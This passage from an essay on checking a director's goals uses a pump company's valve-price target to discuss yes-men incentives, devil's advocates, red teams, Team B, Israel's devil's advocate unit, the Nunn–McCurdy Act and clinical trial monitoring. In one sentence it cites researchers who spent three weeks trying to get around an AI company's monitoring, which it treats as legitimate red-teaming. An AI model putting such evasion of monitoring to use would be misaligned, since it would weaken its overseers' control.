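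Evaluators could also move between companies every year or two. They would have less time to become attached to one laboratory, and each would expect a successor to check their work, as the loan officers did. The companies would worry about trade secrets reaching their rivals, so the evaluators would need strict confidentiality rules. They would also have to keep good records, since much of what a resident learns, such as which team tends to play down its problems, isn't usually written down.

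## Getting real objections from devil's advocates, red teams and dissenters

Suppose the head of finance now chooses the accountant, pays a fixed fee and decides whether to rehire. The accountant no longer depends on the director for money but may still soften an objection out of deference. Some of this is ordinary politeness, as with the pathologists who didn't want to upset a colleague. But the company may also encourage it by accident, because the head of finance doesn't know what valves cost and will probably ask the director whether the accountant's report was any good before renewing the contract in July. The director is likely to be more impressed by a report that matches what they already think.

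### Guessing what the director thinks

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, built an economic model of this problem. A company wants a worker to put effort into finding the truth but can't directly measure how well the worker has done, so it compares the worker's report with a supervisor's opinion. This is a reasonable test if the supervisor knows something about the subject, because a careful report will usually be closer to that opinion than a careless one. Rewarding agreement therefore gives the worker a reason to make an effort.

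The trouble starts when the worker has some idea of what the supervisor thinks, and can get closer still by leaning towards it. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how far this can go. The accountant has an estimate, a, of suppliers' margins from their accounts, and a hunch, h, about what the director believes the margins are. Let A be the variance of the error in the accounts, D the variance of the error in the director's belief, and H the variance of the error in the hunch. If the reward shrinks with the square of the gap between the report and the director's belief, and the errors are unrelated and bell-shaped, the best-paid report is:

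report = a + w(h − a), where w = (A + D) / (A + D + H)

An accountant who only wanted to be right would also give the director's belief some weight, since it is evidence about margins. But that weight would be just A / (A + D + H).

Suppose the accounts are typically off by 2 points, the director by 6 and the accountant's hunch by 3, so A, D and H are 4, 36 and 9. The accounts point to a 6% margin, and the accountant suspects that the director believes it is 25%. An honest report would give a margin of 7.6%, which means a supplier would lose money at $8.50. The best-paid report would give 21.5%, which makes the target look easy to meet.

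The weight on the hunch, w, also grows when the director is less reliable. If the director were typically off by 12 points instead of 6, w would rise from 0.82 to 0.94, because the truth would be less useful for predicting what the director believes. If the accountant had no idea what the director thought, w would fall to zero and an honest report would pay best. This is another reason to get the accountant's first verdict before revealing the director's case.

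In Prendergast's model, the incentive pay meant to make people work also makes them want to conform, even though nobody asks for flattery. Prendergast shows that a company may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep its workers honest. The model also predicts that companies will centralize more decisions, since there is little point in consulting someone who will tell you what you already think.

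The accountant can collect a flat fee without reading much. Occasional rechecks, as in Gujarat, would discourage this on factual questions. For questions with no answer to check, such as the value of a second supplier, the company could pay for visible work, like interviewing the head of operations and reading the strike records, whatever the accountant concludes.

The model leaves out professional pride, which makes some reviewers blunter than you would expect from their incentives. It also leaves out what happens to the director's reputation if the accountant is right.

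### Why stopping looks bad

People who stick with a failing project seem to earn trust for it, which gives a director another reason to escalate commitment. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) analyzed three online experiments with a total of 3,888 participants before exclusions. The first two tested how observers judge someone who persists.

In the first, 429 people read about a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive paid to finish the inferior product, and others that the executive abandoned it. Finishing it is hard to defend on the merits. When earlier researchers used a nearly identical scenario in which nobody had spent anything yet, more than 85% of participants declined to invest. Even so, participants rated the executive who carried on higher for integrity (4.10 against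 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The gap in rated ability was smaller and could be due to chance. Participants also rated this executive as funnier, so some of the effect may just be general liking.

In the second experiment, 602 participants decided how much of a small bonus to send to a player who had supposedly faced the same choice. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the player could return some of it. Participants sent an average of 60% of the bonus to players who had persisted and 47% to those who had stopped.

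The third experiment suggests that the observers' judgment had some basis. People who chose to persist later returned 35% of the money, compared with 31% for those who stopped. Telling people that somebody would see their choice didn't change how many persisted. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have absorbed how others will judge them. If so, reviewing the target in private wouldn't help the director much.

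The experiments involved small sums and players who were strangers, and none included a reviewer. A board that has worked with a director for years can judge the director's character on more than one decision. But the results suggest that an accountant who recommends dropping the target is asking the director to risk the board's trust, and an accountant who senses this may hold back. Dorison and colleagues argue that persistence looks like integrity because the person's actions match their earlier words. If so, the accountant might do better to present a new target as a way to keep the original promise of cheaper pumps that work.

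### Assigning somebody to object

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its preferred option, whatever they privately think. Because objecting is part of the job, the advocate has less to fear and the director has less reason to take offense.

The case for using a devil's advocate rests largely on a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also report that in past research, groups performed better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, accept that the technique improves decisions but point out that it also structures the discussion, which might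 explain some of the improvement.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who really held the minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate. The others in the group knew that the first kind privately agreed with the position they had to argue, knew that the second disagreed with it, and didn't know what the third believed. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three.

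The most surprising of these results is that even an advocate who was known to believe the argument had less effect than a real dissenter, apparently just because they had been given the role. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, whereas a sincere opponent jolts you into rethinking. If that is right, a director who finds a colleague with real doubts should not introduce them as a devil's advocate.

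Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are more compatible than they seem. Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth and colleagues compared a devil's advocate with something better. A role-player could easily be better than nothing but worse than that alternative. An earlier study that Nemeth and colleagues describe is more worrying, because in it a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. That study measured thoughts, not decisions, but a director could leave such a meeting more confident in the 15% target.

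### Finding somebody who disagrees

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared real and assigned disagreement in three-person groups, using 201 managers and employees from businesses and public organizations. In some groups all three members had independently preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Half of the conditions also included a devil's advocate. The study measured how strongly the groups favored information that supported the option they already preferred.

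Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, and lower confidence was an important reason. People who are less sure of an option have more reason to look for evidence against it. A less confident director might ask for a supplier's accounts instead of another trade magazine article. The groups didn't necessarily make better decisions, because a balanced search can still end in a bad choice.

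Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured decisions by asking 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone, which psychologists call a hidden profile. In the pump company's version, three managers all know two arguments for the 15% target, the savings and the promise to the board. Only the engineer knows about the repair bills, only the accountant about supplier margins, and only the head of operations about the risk of a strike. If every argument has equal weight, each manager sees two for the target and one against, and approves it, even though together they know three against it.

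Groups are bad at pooling information that is scattered among their members. In the original 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the information, but only 18% did when it was scattered. People tend to bring up what everybody already knows and facts that support their own preference. They may also settle on a choice by comparing preferences before they have discussed the facts.

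When all three members of a group started out preferring the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed beforehand did significantly better, even when every member was wrong. They did better still if one member already favored the best candidate. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense, though it also made the discussion somewhat less biased.

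This is good evidence that a dissenter can be useful without being right. An engineer who wrongly believes that the pump company should make its own valves might still start an argument in which the repair bills come up. One dissenter was also enough, since groups in which all three members disagreed did no better than groups with only one dissenter.

Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help, but only 12% of their divided groups found the best option, compared with 24% of groups that agreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues consider their own experiment a sounder test because they controlled the disagreement directly and made sure it didn't depend on a member already having the right answer. With four candidates and three members, everyone could disagree and still be wrong. Their result is probably the better guide, but it comes from groups making one decision about a case the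 researchers had written.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) is the closest test of a long delegation. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions, so they could keep funding a losing alternative or move away from it. Some groups had members with different initial preferences, and some had a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both.

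One possible explanation for the combination is that a real dissenter gets tired or gives in after losing the first vote, and an assigned role keeps the objection from being dropped in later rounds. That is speculation, but it would matter a lot for a target that comes up for re-authorization every quarter. It is also a little hard to reconcile with Nemeth's finding that the role itself weakens a dissenter, though the two experiments measured different things. A role could make people think less creatively about an objection while still stopping them from forgetting it. Less escalation isn't always an improvement either, because some projects that look bad in their second year recover in their third. Greitemeyer and colleagues leave open whether the groups' behavior was rational.

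### What a red team adds

A red team is a separate group whose job is to attack a plan or build a rival assessment of it. A devil's advocate can do the job with nothing except an argumentative afternoon. People use the terms loosely, but the practical differences are these:

| | Devil's advocate | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The papers the group already has | Original records, interviews and tests |
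| Time | A meeting, or a few days | Weeks or months |
| Staff | A member of the group | People with no part in the plan |

The two METR and Redwood researchers who spent three weeks trying to get around OpenAI's monitoring were a red team in this sense. In intelligence work, the term often has a narrower meaning. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes red teaming as playing the adversary and looking at the world from its point of view.

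The pump company could do this by asking an engineer and a cost accountant to spend two weeks acting as a valve supplier contracted to sell at $8.50 a valve. The two would get a real supplier's cost sheet and be told to stay in business. They would soon find that making the valves honestly loses 90 cents each, or $900,000 a year, and start looking for savings that the contract doesn't forbid, such as cheaper seals, lower wages or untreated waste. A devil's advocate could suggest any of these in a meeting, but the red team would know which ones save enough to matter, and could buy a few valves with cheap seals to see how often they leak.

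### Team B

The CIA ran an experiment of this kind in 1976. Its own analysts, Team A, wrote the usual estimate of Soviet strategic forces, while outside experts, Team B, used the same secret intelligence to write competing ones. The best-known of Team B's three panels, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Its report stated that the organizers had picked members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus.

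The panel was well designed by the standard of the dissent experiments. Its members believed what they were arguing, and they had access to the evidence and months to study it. They were still wrong on important points. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as it turned out to have. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the lack of evidence could mean the Soviets had already deployed one.

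A sincere dissenter makes other people think harder, but sincerity doesn't make the dissenter's numbers more accurate. Choosing dissenters for their conclusions also makes the result fairly predictable, so the principal learns very little from their disagreement alone. If the pump company appoints an engineer who has opposed every price cut for ten years, the director already knows the verdict will be "stop" and can learn something new only from the evidence behind it.

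If both finding a system and finding nothing counted as confirmation of the threat in the submarine argument, no discovery could have changed the panel's mind. To avoid the same problem, the company could ask any objector to write down in advance what would make them withdraw the objection. For example, an engineer might write, "I'll drop this if fewer than one valve in 400 leaks," which the director can test.

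### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, has had a permanent unit to challenge its assumptions since the 1970s. A commission of inquiry recommended the unit after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack in 1973, when Israeli intelligence was convinced that they would not. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "on the contrary".

By 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell. All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* reports that it had two officers, with authority to question only the directorate's research division. Either way, a handful of people had to check assessments of Iran, Hezbollah, the West Bank and Gaza.

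The prevailing view was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* lists four occasions on which the unit's head argued otherwise. He sent notes on September 21 and 26, gave a speech at an annual strategy session the same day as the second note, and presented the argument to the head of military intelligence on September 27. He predicted that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it felt threatened by Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia and signs of recovery in the rival Palestinian Authority. On October 7 Hamas attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people.

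All of this comes from a report by Israel's Channel 12, which quoted a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack. Hanauer and Connell and an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point repeat the report but don't independently confirm it. The officer had an obvious motive to emphasize the warnings. But he wrote that the two notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government, which would have been risky to invent.

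The warnings were also less specific than they seem in hindsight. In the published quotations, the officer gives Hamas's motives and says that a confrontation is coming soon, but doesn't give a date or describe a mass ground invasion. It isn't obvious what a general should have done with that, especially since an alert earlier in the year had apparently come to nothing. The Combating Terrorism Center cites reports that Hamas had planned an attack for that spring and called it off after noticing Israeli preparations. If those reports are right, the earlier alert had worked, but it looked like a false alarm and so made the next warning easier to dismiss.

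A sergeant in Aman's signals intelligence unit had the details the devil's advocate lacked. The sergeant warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely followed a captured plan for invading Israel, and kept warning until days before the attack. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." This was real dissent with strong evidence, but according to a former head of military intelligence, it never reached the top. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone combined the devil's advocate's argument for why Hamas might attack with the sergeant's evidence of how, so this looks a lot like a hidden profile.

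Hanauer and Connell doubt that the unit could have persuaded senior commanders, however many staff it had. They may be right, since the first known request from a senior commander for a skeptical review came in the early hours of October 7. But a larger unit might have found the sergeant's evidence and tested it. Hanauer and Connell suggest that Aman could have played out the captured plan as a war game to see whether Hamas could carry it out. A civilian and a few reservists could hardly have done that for every threat.

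The unit's position was awkward even in better times. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review by the Israeli research institute INSS of a book about the unit, describes how the job of shaking people's confidence strains the unit's relations with the analysts it criticizes. They can come to see the critic as an ill-informed nuisance, and the critic may lose touch with the discussions where relevant information comes up. The book recommends more dialogue with analysts so that they don't take criticism personally. It also finds that the unit worked best when the head of intelligence trusted the person running it. A reviewer therefore needs some goodwill from the people it challenges, and that need could lead it to defer to them.

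The book judges such a unit by whether it creates competition between interpretations, not by whether its predictions come true. This is partly right, because a reviewer can be useful while being wrong. But the standard seems too generous on its own, since Team B created plenty of competition and would meet it.

Aman responded to the failure by enlarging the unit. All Israel News, citing Army Radio, reports that the unit's authority now extends to the whole directorate and that its head is to become a brigadier general, the same rank as Aman's other senior officers. A higher rank should help the head get information and attend the right meetings. It does less to fix the problem of September 2023, when the head spoke up repeatedly and nobody acted.

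Others would rely less on a special unit. BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* reports that the army's own investigation calls for "debate, and constructive disagreement" throughout the directorate, and The Cipher Brief recommends training all analysts to question assumptions instead of depending on lone contrarians. Training might have helped the lieutenant colonel take the sergeant seriously. But Aman probably needs a special unit as well, because general training gives nobody in particular the job of objecting, and a busy organization could easily forget it.

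### Choosing an objector for the valve target

The director's best option is to find a reviewer who already doubts the target. The director can find one by asking several people separately, before any meeting, what price cut they would have chosen and why. If the director announces the 15% first, people may give the answer they think the director wants. Suppose two buyers say 15%, and a manufacturing engineer says 4% because cheap valves leak. The engineer should do the review, with access to the repair records and enough time to test some valves.

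The director should introduce the engineer as someone who disagrees and include them in every quarterly re-authorization, since an objection rejected in January may have better evidence by April. The engineer's manager shouldn't ask the director to grade the reviews. Because the engineer could be wrong, as Team B was, they should state in the review which findings would change their mind.

If nobody doubts the target, the next best option is to have someone write out the full case against it. In Schlitz's interview, Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that does this after choosing a stock. Someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and then has to answer questions about them. In Nemeth's opinion, which is not an experimental result, this is about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. The exercise is, however, much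 more demanding than the lists of advantages and disadvantages that did poorly at reducing escalation.

Length matters because a full case needs evidence. In a ten-minute discussion, a buyer can say "maybe margins are lower than we think" and stop there. To fill five pages, the buyer has to work out how low they would need to be, which is below 15%, because a $10 valve would then cost more than $8.50 to make. The buyer then has to look for a supplier with a margin that low, and the first set of accounts would probably be enough.

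An AI model could write the five pages in a minute, and it's worth asking for them. But the director knows the model would defend the target just as fluently if asked, so its case will probably work more like a devil's advocate's than a dissenter's. The model also can't phone a supplier unless someone lets it. A sensible compromise is to have the model draft the case and the buyer spend the saved days checking its three most damaging claims.

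## When reviews happen and what the reviewer can stop

Suppose the engineer has tested the new valves and found that the cheap ones leak. How much money this finding saves depends on when the company next reviews the target and what the engineer can do if the director disagrees.

### Fixed dates and triggering events

The pump company reviews the target every quarter. Because the date is fixed, nobody has to notice a problem first, so the review can catch a decline in quality too slow to alarm anyone in a given week. But the review may come months after a problem starts. The company buys about 83,000 valves a month. If a supplier switches to a seal that causes one extra failure per 200 valves, each month's deliveries lead to about $125,000 in repairs. A switch just after the January review would cost about $375,000 by the April review.

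The company could also hold a review after certain events, such as a foundry fire, a supplier's bankruptcy or a breach of the failure limit that the director set in January. That review could start the same day, but somebody has to report the event, and the people who learn of it first may have reasons to keep quiet.

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, found this problem in commercial lending. Closer monitoring of lenders and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation of commitment. But some lenders avoided downgrading a borrower's risk rating because a downgrade would trigger these measures, and they escalated their commitment to those borrowers. A bank that judged the policy only by its downgraded loans would overrate it, because it would miss the loans that lenders had avoided downgrading.

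People have more reason to avoid setting off a trigger when they expect a harsh response. Many loan contracts let the bank step in if the borrower's results are bad. Once a bank has insured itself against the borrower's default, it has less reason to be flexible, and borrowers become slower to recognize losses in their accounts. A trigger should therefore lead to a review, not an automatic punishment.

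When a review has a fixed date, hiding a bad number doesn't postpone it. At the bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers, the officers reported more honestly because they expected a scheduled handover. People can still make their work look better before a date they know about, so an occasional review on a random day is worth adding, like the surprise visits in Gujarat.

### A trigger for weapons programs

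The Nunn–McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the US Department of Defense to tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapons program rises too far above the estimate. A "significant" breach is a rise of at least 15% over the current estimate or 30% over the original one (Congressional Research Service, *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, 2016). For a "critical" breach, the thresholds are 25% and 50%.

In the defense act for 2006, Congress added the comparison with the original estimate. Until then, the department could avoid a breach by updating the estimate. Three 10% rises in a row, with a new estimate after each, would never reach the 15% limit, even though they total 33%. The change put 11 more programs in breach. The pump company should likewise compare valve failures with last year's rate, not last quarter's.

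Since 2009, the Department of Defense has had to end any program with a critical breach unless the Secretary of Defense certifies four things within 60 days of a report to Congress. The program must be essential to national security, its new cost estimate must be reasonable, it must be a higher priority than the programs whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and its managers must be able to control further costs. If the program continues, the department must also restructure it and, in most cases, approve it again.

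This is a re-authorization in which the default is to stop, but few programs do. The Congressional Research Service reports 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical. It names three programs from that period that ended after a critical breach, or one for every eight critical breaches: the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a set of radios for ground vehicles. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from an advocacy group, gives the figure as four of 37 programs. The fourth is probably a naval missile defense program that the department cancelled in 2001. The fact sheet also counts the 37 breaches as programs, although several programs had more than one breach. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) counts 24 breaches over ten years from 2012,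 half of them critical.

The Secretary recertified Sentinel, a new nuclear missile, even though its cost had risen by 81%, according to POGO. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that Sentinel accounted for over $36 billion of a $49.3 billion cost increase across 30 programs. The program was still going in February 2026, though with software delays (Scanlon, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*). Recertification may have been right, because a missile can be necessary even when it is badly over budget. But the Secretary runs the department that wants the missile, so this is closer to self-review than to independent review. It is also hard for outsiders to disprove the claim that a weapon is essential to national security.

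The trigger has faults that a company could easily copy. One is that managers can avoid it. The Congressional Research Service cites a media report that a Marine Corps program cut its planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

A sensible decision can also cause a breach. When the department cut its order for a small bomb almost in half, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the fixed development costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the total cost per bomb rose by 17%, a significant breach. Losey (2024) reported in *Grey Wolf helicopter cuts lead to cost overrun breach* that cuts to the order for an Air Force helicopter caused a critical breach in 2024.

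The process is also slow. Up to 255 days can pass between when a manager first reasonably believes that a critical breach has occurred and when the Secretary issues a certification. Senator John Tower complained in 1981 that such reports were like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". The department argues that early warnings can be premature, and that its leaders need a chance to bring costs down before they alert Congress.

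Finally, the law does not cover the cost of running and supporting a weapon, which analysts estimate at two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost. A program can stay within its limits by buying equipment that is expensive to maintain, much as the purchasing agent can meet its price target with valves that are expensive to repair.

Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year in the period starting in 1997 to about 2.4 a year in the decade starting in 2012. The law may have helped, but tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programs could also explain the drop, and few analysts credit the law for it.

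### Why a correct objection may change nothing

Most reviewers can only advise. Psychologists study advice by asking people to estimate something, such as the distance between two cities, showing them another person's estimate, and letting them revise. They then calculate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the person's own estimate and the advice are equally good, the best weight is usually about 0.5. Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, the average weight was 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because there are signs that experiments finding low weights were less likely to get published.

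Suppose the director believes that suppliers earn a 25% margin and the accountant reports 6%. If the director gives the accountant's figure a weight of 0.39, the director's new estimate is 17.6%. At that margin a $10 valve costs $8.24 to make, so the $8.50 target still looks possible and the director keeps it. The target looks impossible only if the director's estimate falls below 15%, which would take a weight of about 0.53. Even a director who weighted the two figures equally would therefore keep the target.

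People give more weight to advisers they believe are good. The average weight was 0.48 for advisers the researchers described as experts or otherwise reliable, 0.37 for those they described neutrally, and 0.32 for those they described as poor. These descriptions predicted the weight better than the accuracy of the advice did. A company should therefore tell the director why the accountant is qualified, but it should also check that the qualifications are real.

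The weight people gave advice also depended on the type of question. When they knew nothing special about the adviser, the weight was 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions and only 0.35 on questions with one right answer. That is unfortunate for the director, since outsiders are most useful on factual questions like supplier margins.

Adding more reviewers may not help much. Yaniv (2012) notes that people give the opinions of others about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. In experiments with several advisers, people also favored the opinions closest to their own and ignored distant ones, so the director might take an estimate of 20% more seriously than the correct 6%. One explanation Yaniv mentions is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If that is right, the accountant should hand over the suppliers' accounts and not just a number.

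In nearly all of these experiments, strangers exchanged estimates through a computer, and little depended on the answer. A director might listen more to a respected colleague, or less after making a promise to the board. The average can also hide different strategies. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a newer meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, examines them. If four directors in ten accept an objection completely and six ignore it, the average weight is 0.4, although nobody has compromised. When the choice is between continuing and stopping, the number of people who accept the objection matters more than how far the average person moves.

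### A scale of powers

A company that expects the director to underweight good objections can give the reviewer more than a right to advise.

| Reviewer's power | What happens if the director disagrees |
|---|---|
| Advise | The director can carry on without responding |
| Require a written reply | The director can carry on after giving reasons that the board can read |
| Delay | New contracts wait for a fixed period |
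| Second signature | New contracts need the reviewer's agreement, but existing ones continue |
| Stop | The whole task ends unless the board restarts it |

Advice takes little effort to give, but people can ignore it, as Israeli commanders seem to have done with the devil's advocate's warnings in September 2023. Requiring a written reply adds little work. The trial protocol *Raloxifene augmentation in men and women with a schizophrenia spectrum disorder* provides for a board of independent experts to advise the sponsor, the organization responsible for the trial. If the sponsor doesn't follow the advice in full, it must send it to the medical ethics board with an explanation. The director would similarly have to explain what is wrong with the suppliers' accounts, and the next reviewer could read the answer. But a director with an AI model can produce a plausible reply to anything, so somebody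 has to check it.

A second signature makes sense for a few decisions that matter a lot. At one large European bank, loan officers can approve ordinary applications alone, but the risk department must evaluate any above certain limits. If every decision needed two signatures, the second person would probably start signing without reading.

### How clinical trials use advice

A reviewer can be influential without formal power if the evidence is good and everyone has agreed on the rules beforehand. In clinical trials, the sponsor appoints a data monitoring committee to look at results as they come in. Under the US drug regulator's 2024 draft guidance, the committee's main job is to recommend whether to continue, modify or stop the trial, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*. The committee is purely advisory and the sponsor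 remains responsible for the trial, according to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*.

The sponsor therefore chooses its own reviewer, as the factories in Gujarat did. But ideally, only the committee's members see which treatment is doing better while the trial is running. The sponsor can't easily dispute results it hasn't seen, which probably makes it reluctant to overrule the committee.

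Committees have to balance two interests. Ashby and Machin (1993), in *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, point out that continuing may harm the patients about to receive what looks like the worse treatment, while stopping may deprive later patients of a reliable answer.

Frequent checks also increase the risk of stopping because of a chance result. If two treatments are equally good, one test at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time, and at least one of five evenly spaced tests will do so about 14% of the time. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, warns that unplanned checks after very few events are likely to catch a random extreme and greatly overestimate the benefit.

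Stopping boundaries reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence early in the trial. Under the O'Brien–Fleming method, the difference at check k out of K planned checks must reach:

boundary = C × √(K/k) standard errors

The constant C keeps the total chance of a false finding at 5%. With two checks, C is about 1.98, so the difference has to reach 2.80 standard errors halfway through but only 1.98 at the end.

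Trials apply such rules with some discretion. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, reprints a plan with one check after 528 events. If the trial looks futile at that check, the researchers can still continue it for other reasons. The plan for a trial of stroke patients, *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, sets no fixed schedule for checks but suggests that the committee may need a difference of at least three standard errors to justify stopping.

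*The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues, 2008) covers 586 trials from eight major journals that reported checking results while they were still running, most of them with a committee.

| Outcome | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Continued as planned | 76% |
| Stopped early for benefit | 9% |
| Stopped early for harm | 4% |
| Stopped for futility | 5% |
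| Stopped early for other reasons | 4% |

Most of the rest ran longer than planned. The trials date from 2000 to 2005. The true share that stopped early may be higher, because researchers may never publish a trial that ends early.

Stopping a trial for harm or futility is the closest equivalent to withdrawing a flawed goal, and it happened in about one trial in twelve. Weapons programs ended slightly more often after a critical breach, but they were already in serious trouble, while the trials were ordinary. This rough comparison gives no reason to think that a legal presumption of termination achieves more than advice from people with better evidence.

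### Whether the reviewer should have a veto

A veto would prevent directors from ignoring good advice. The main objection is that it makes the reviewer a second principal, who can also be wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 goals are flawed, and the reviewer objects to half of the flawed goals and a tenth of the sound ones. A reviewer with a veto would stop 15 flawed goals and 7 sound ones. If the reviewer could only advise and the director accepted 40% of the objections in each group, the company would stop 6 flawed goals and about 3 sound ones.

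The veto looks better in this example if a flawed goal does as much harm as a sound one does good. But everyone can see the mistake when an approved goal goes badly, while nobody finds out what a rejected goal would have achieved. A reviewer who is blamed for disasters but gets no credit for successes will tend to reject too much. The director may also become less careful, expecting the reviewer to catch mistakes.

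The objection is weaker when the damage would fall on outsiders. Better advice won't help if the director understands that a foundry is poisoning a river but prefers the savings. The objection is also weaker when the damage is permanent, because the company can revive a target it wrongly rejected but can't undo a death. In both cases a veto seems justified, provided someone other than the director can overturn it.

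### Pausing and redirecting

A power to pause avoids most of the harm of a mistaken veto. Work on the seven sound goals in the example would be delayed and then continue. A pause also gives people time to settle the facts, for instance by testing more valves. Trials sometimes allow for this. The protocol *Non-inferiority of short-term urethral catheterization following fistula repair surgery* allows the monitoring board to recommend a temporary halt to recruitment instead of an end to the study.

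Letting the reviewer redirect the work is riskier, because a reviewer who rewrites the goal becomes its author. If the accountant replaces the 15% target with a 5% one in April, the July review is a self-review, and the accountant will usually be tempted to defend the earlier choice.

Changing a trial's aims after seeing the results can also make its conclusions unreliable. Tharmanathan and colleagues found 28 trials in which recommendations based on early results could have biased the outcome. Almost all involved changing the number of patients, and four also involved changing what the trial measured. Tharmanathan and colleagues compare changing the measure to moving a bet to the winning horse partway through a race.

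The changes don't always favor the sponsor. In one of these trials, CAPRICORN, researchers testing a heart drug originally planned to compare death rates. The monitoring committee noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, which left the trial too small to give a clear answer. The separate committee that ran the trial then changed the main measure to deaths or heart-related hospital admissions, and tightened the p-value threshold for deaths alone from 0.05 to 0.005. The p-value for deaths was 0.03, which would have been a success under the original plan but was a failure under the new one. The new main measure also showed no clear benefit.

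The American regulator's guidance, which Tharmanathan and colleagues quote, recommends that people who haven't seen the early results propose any changes not driven by safety. The pump company can't follow this exactly, because the director needs to know what went wrong to set a better target. But it can still separate the roles. The accountant can pause the work and explain the objection, the director can write the new target, and someone else can review it. The accountant can also say what price cut suppliers could afford, as long as the director treats this as advice.

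### Dates, triggers and powers for the valve target

The company could combine them like this:

| When | Who reports it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter, and on one random day a year | The head of finance | The accountant reviews the target and the director replies in writing |
| Valve leaks exceed last year's rate by one in 400 | The quality department | The engineer can pause new contracts |
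| A supplier closes or market prices jump by 10% | Any employee | The accountant reviews the target within a week |
| A contract would leave only one supplier | The ordering system | The head of operations must also sign |
| A supplier appears to be dumping waste illegally | Anyone, including outsiders | The head of finance stops orders from that supplier until the board decides |

None of these reports should come only from the purchasing agent and the director, because the price target gives both a reason to overlook bad news. The head of finance should also check whether suspiciously many results fall just inside the limits, as the auditors' dust readings did in Gujarat.

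The leak trigger should use tests of newly delivered valves, since repair bills may not arrive until months after installation. The trigger also has to allow for chance. If one valve in 400 normally leaks and the company tests 400 a month, it will find two or more leaks in about 26% of months even when nothing has changed. If it tests 4,000 a month and triggers a review at 16 or more leaks, false alarms will occur in about 5% of months. If the leak rate doubles, reviews will occur in about 84% of months.

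The pause should apply only to new contracts. If it also blocked deliveries under existing ones, the production line would run out of valves and stop, so the engineer would hesitate to use the pause. Ten working days should be enough to test more valves.

The company also has to decide what happens on the eleventh day. If the agent automatically resumes work, the director can just wait out the pause. If new contracts stay blocked until the engineer agrees, the engineer has a veto. Instead, the head of finance could decide after reading the engineer's objection and the director's reply. The engineer would then need new evidence to pause the work again for the same reason.

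## Testing the reviewer and counting the cost

Suppose the pump company sends all its large purchasing targets to the accountant, who approves 39 of the first 40. If only one of the 40 was flawed and the accountant rejected it, the accountant made no mistakes. If ten were flawed, the accountant missed at least nine. The approval rate is 97.5% either way, and it would be the same for someone who approved 39 targets without reading them and rejected one for show.

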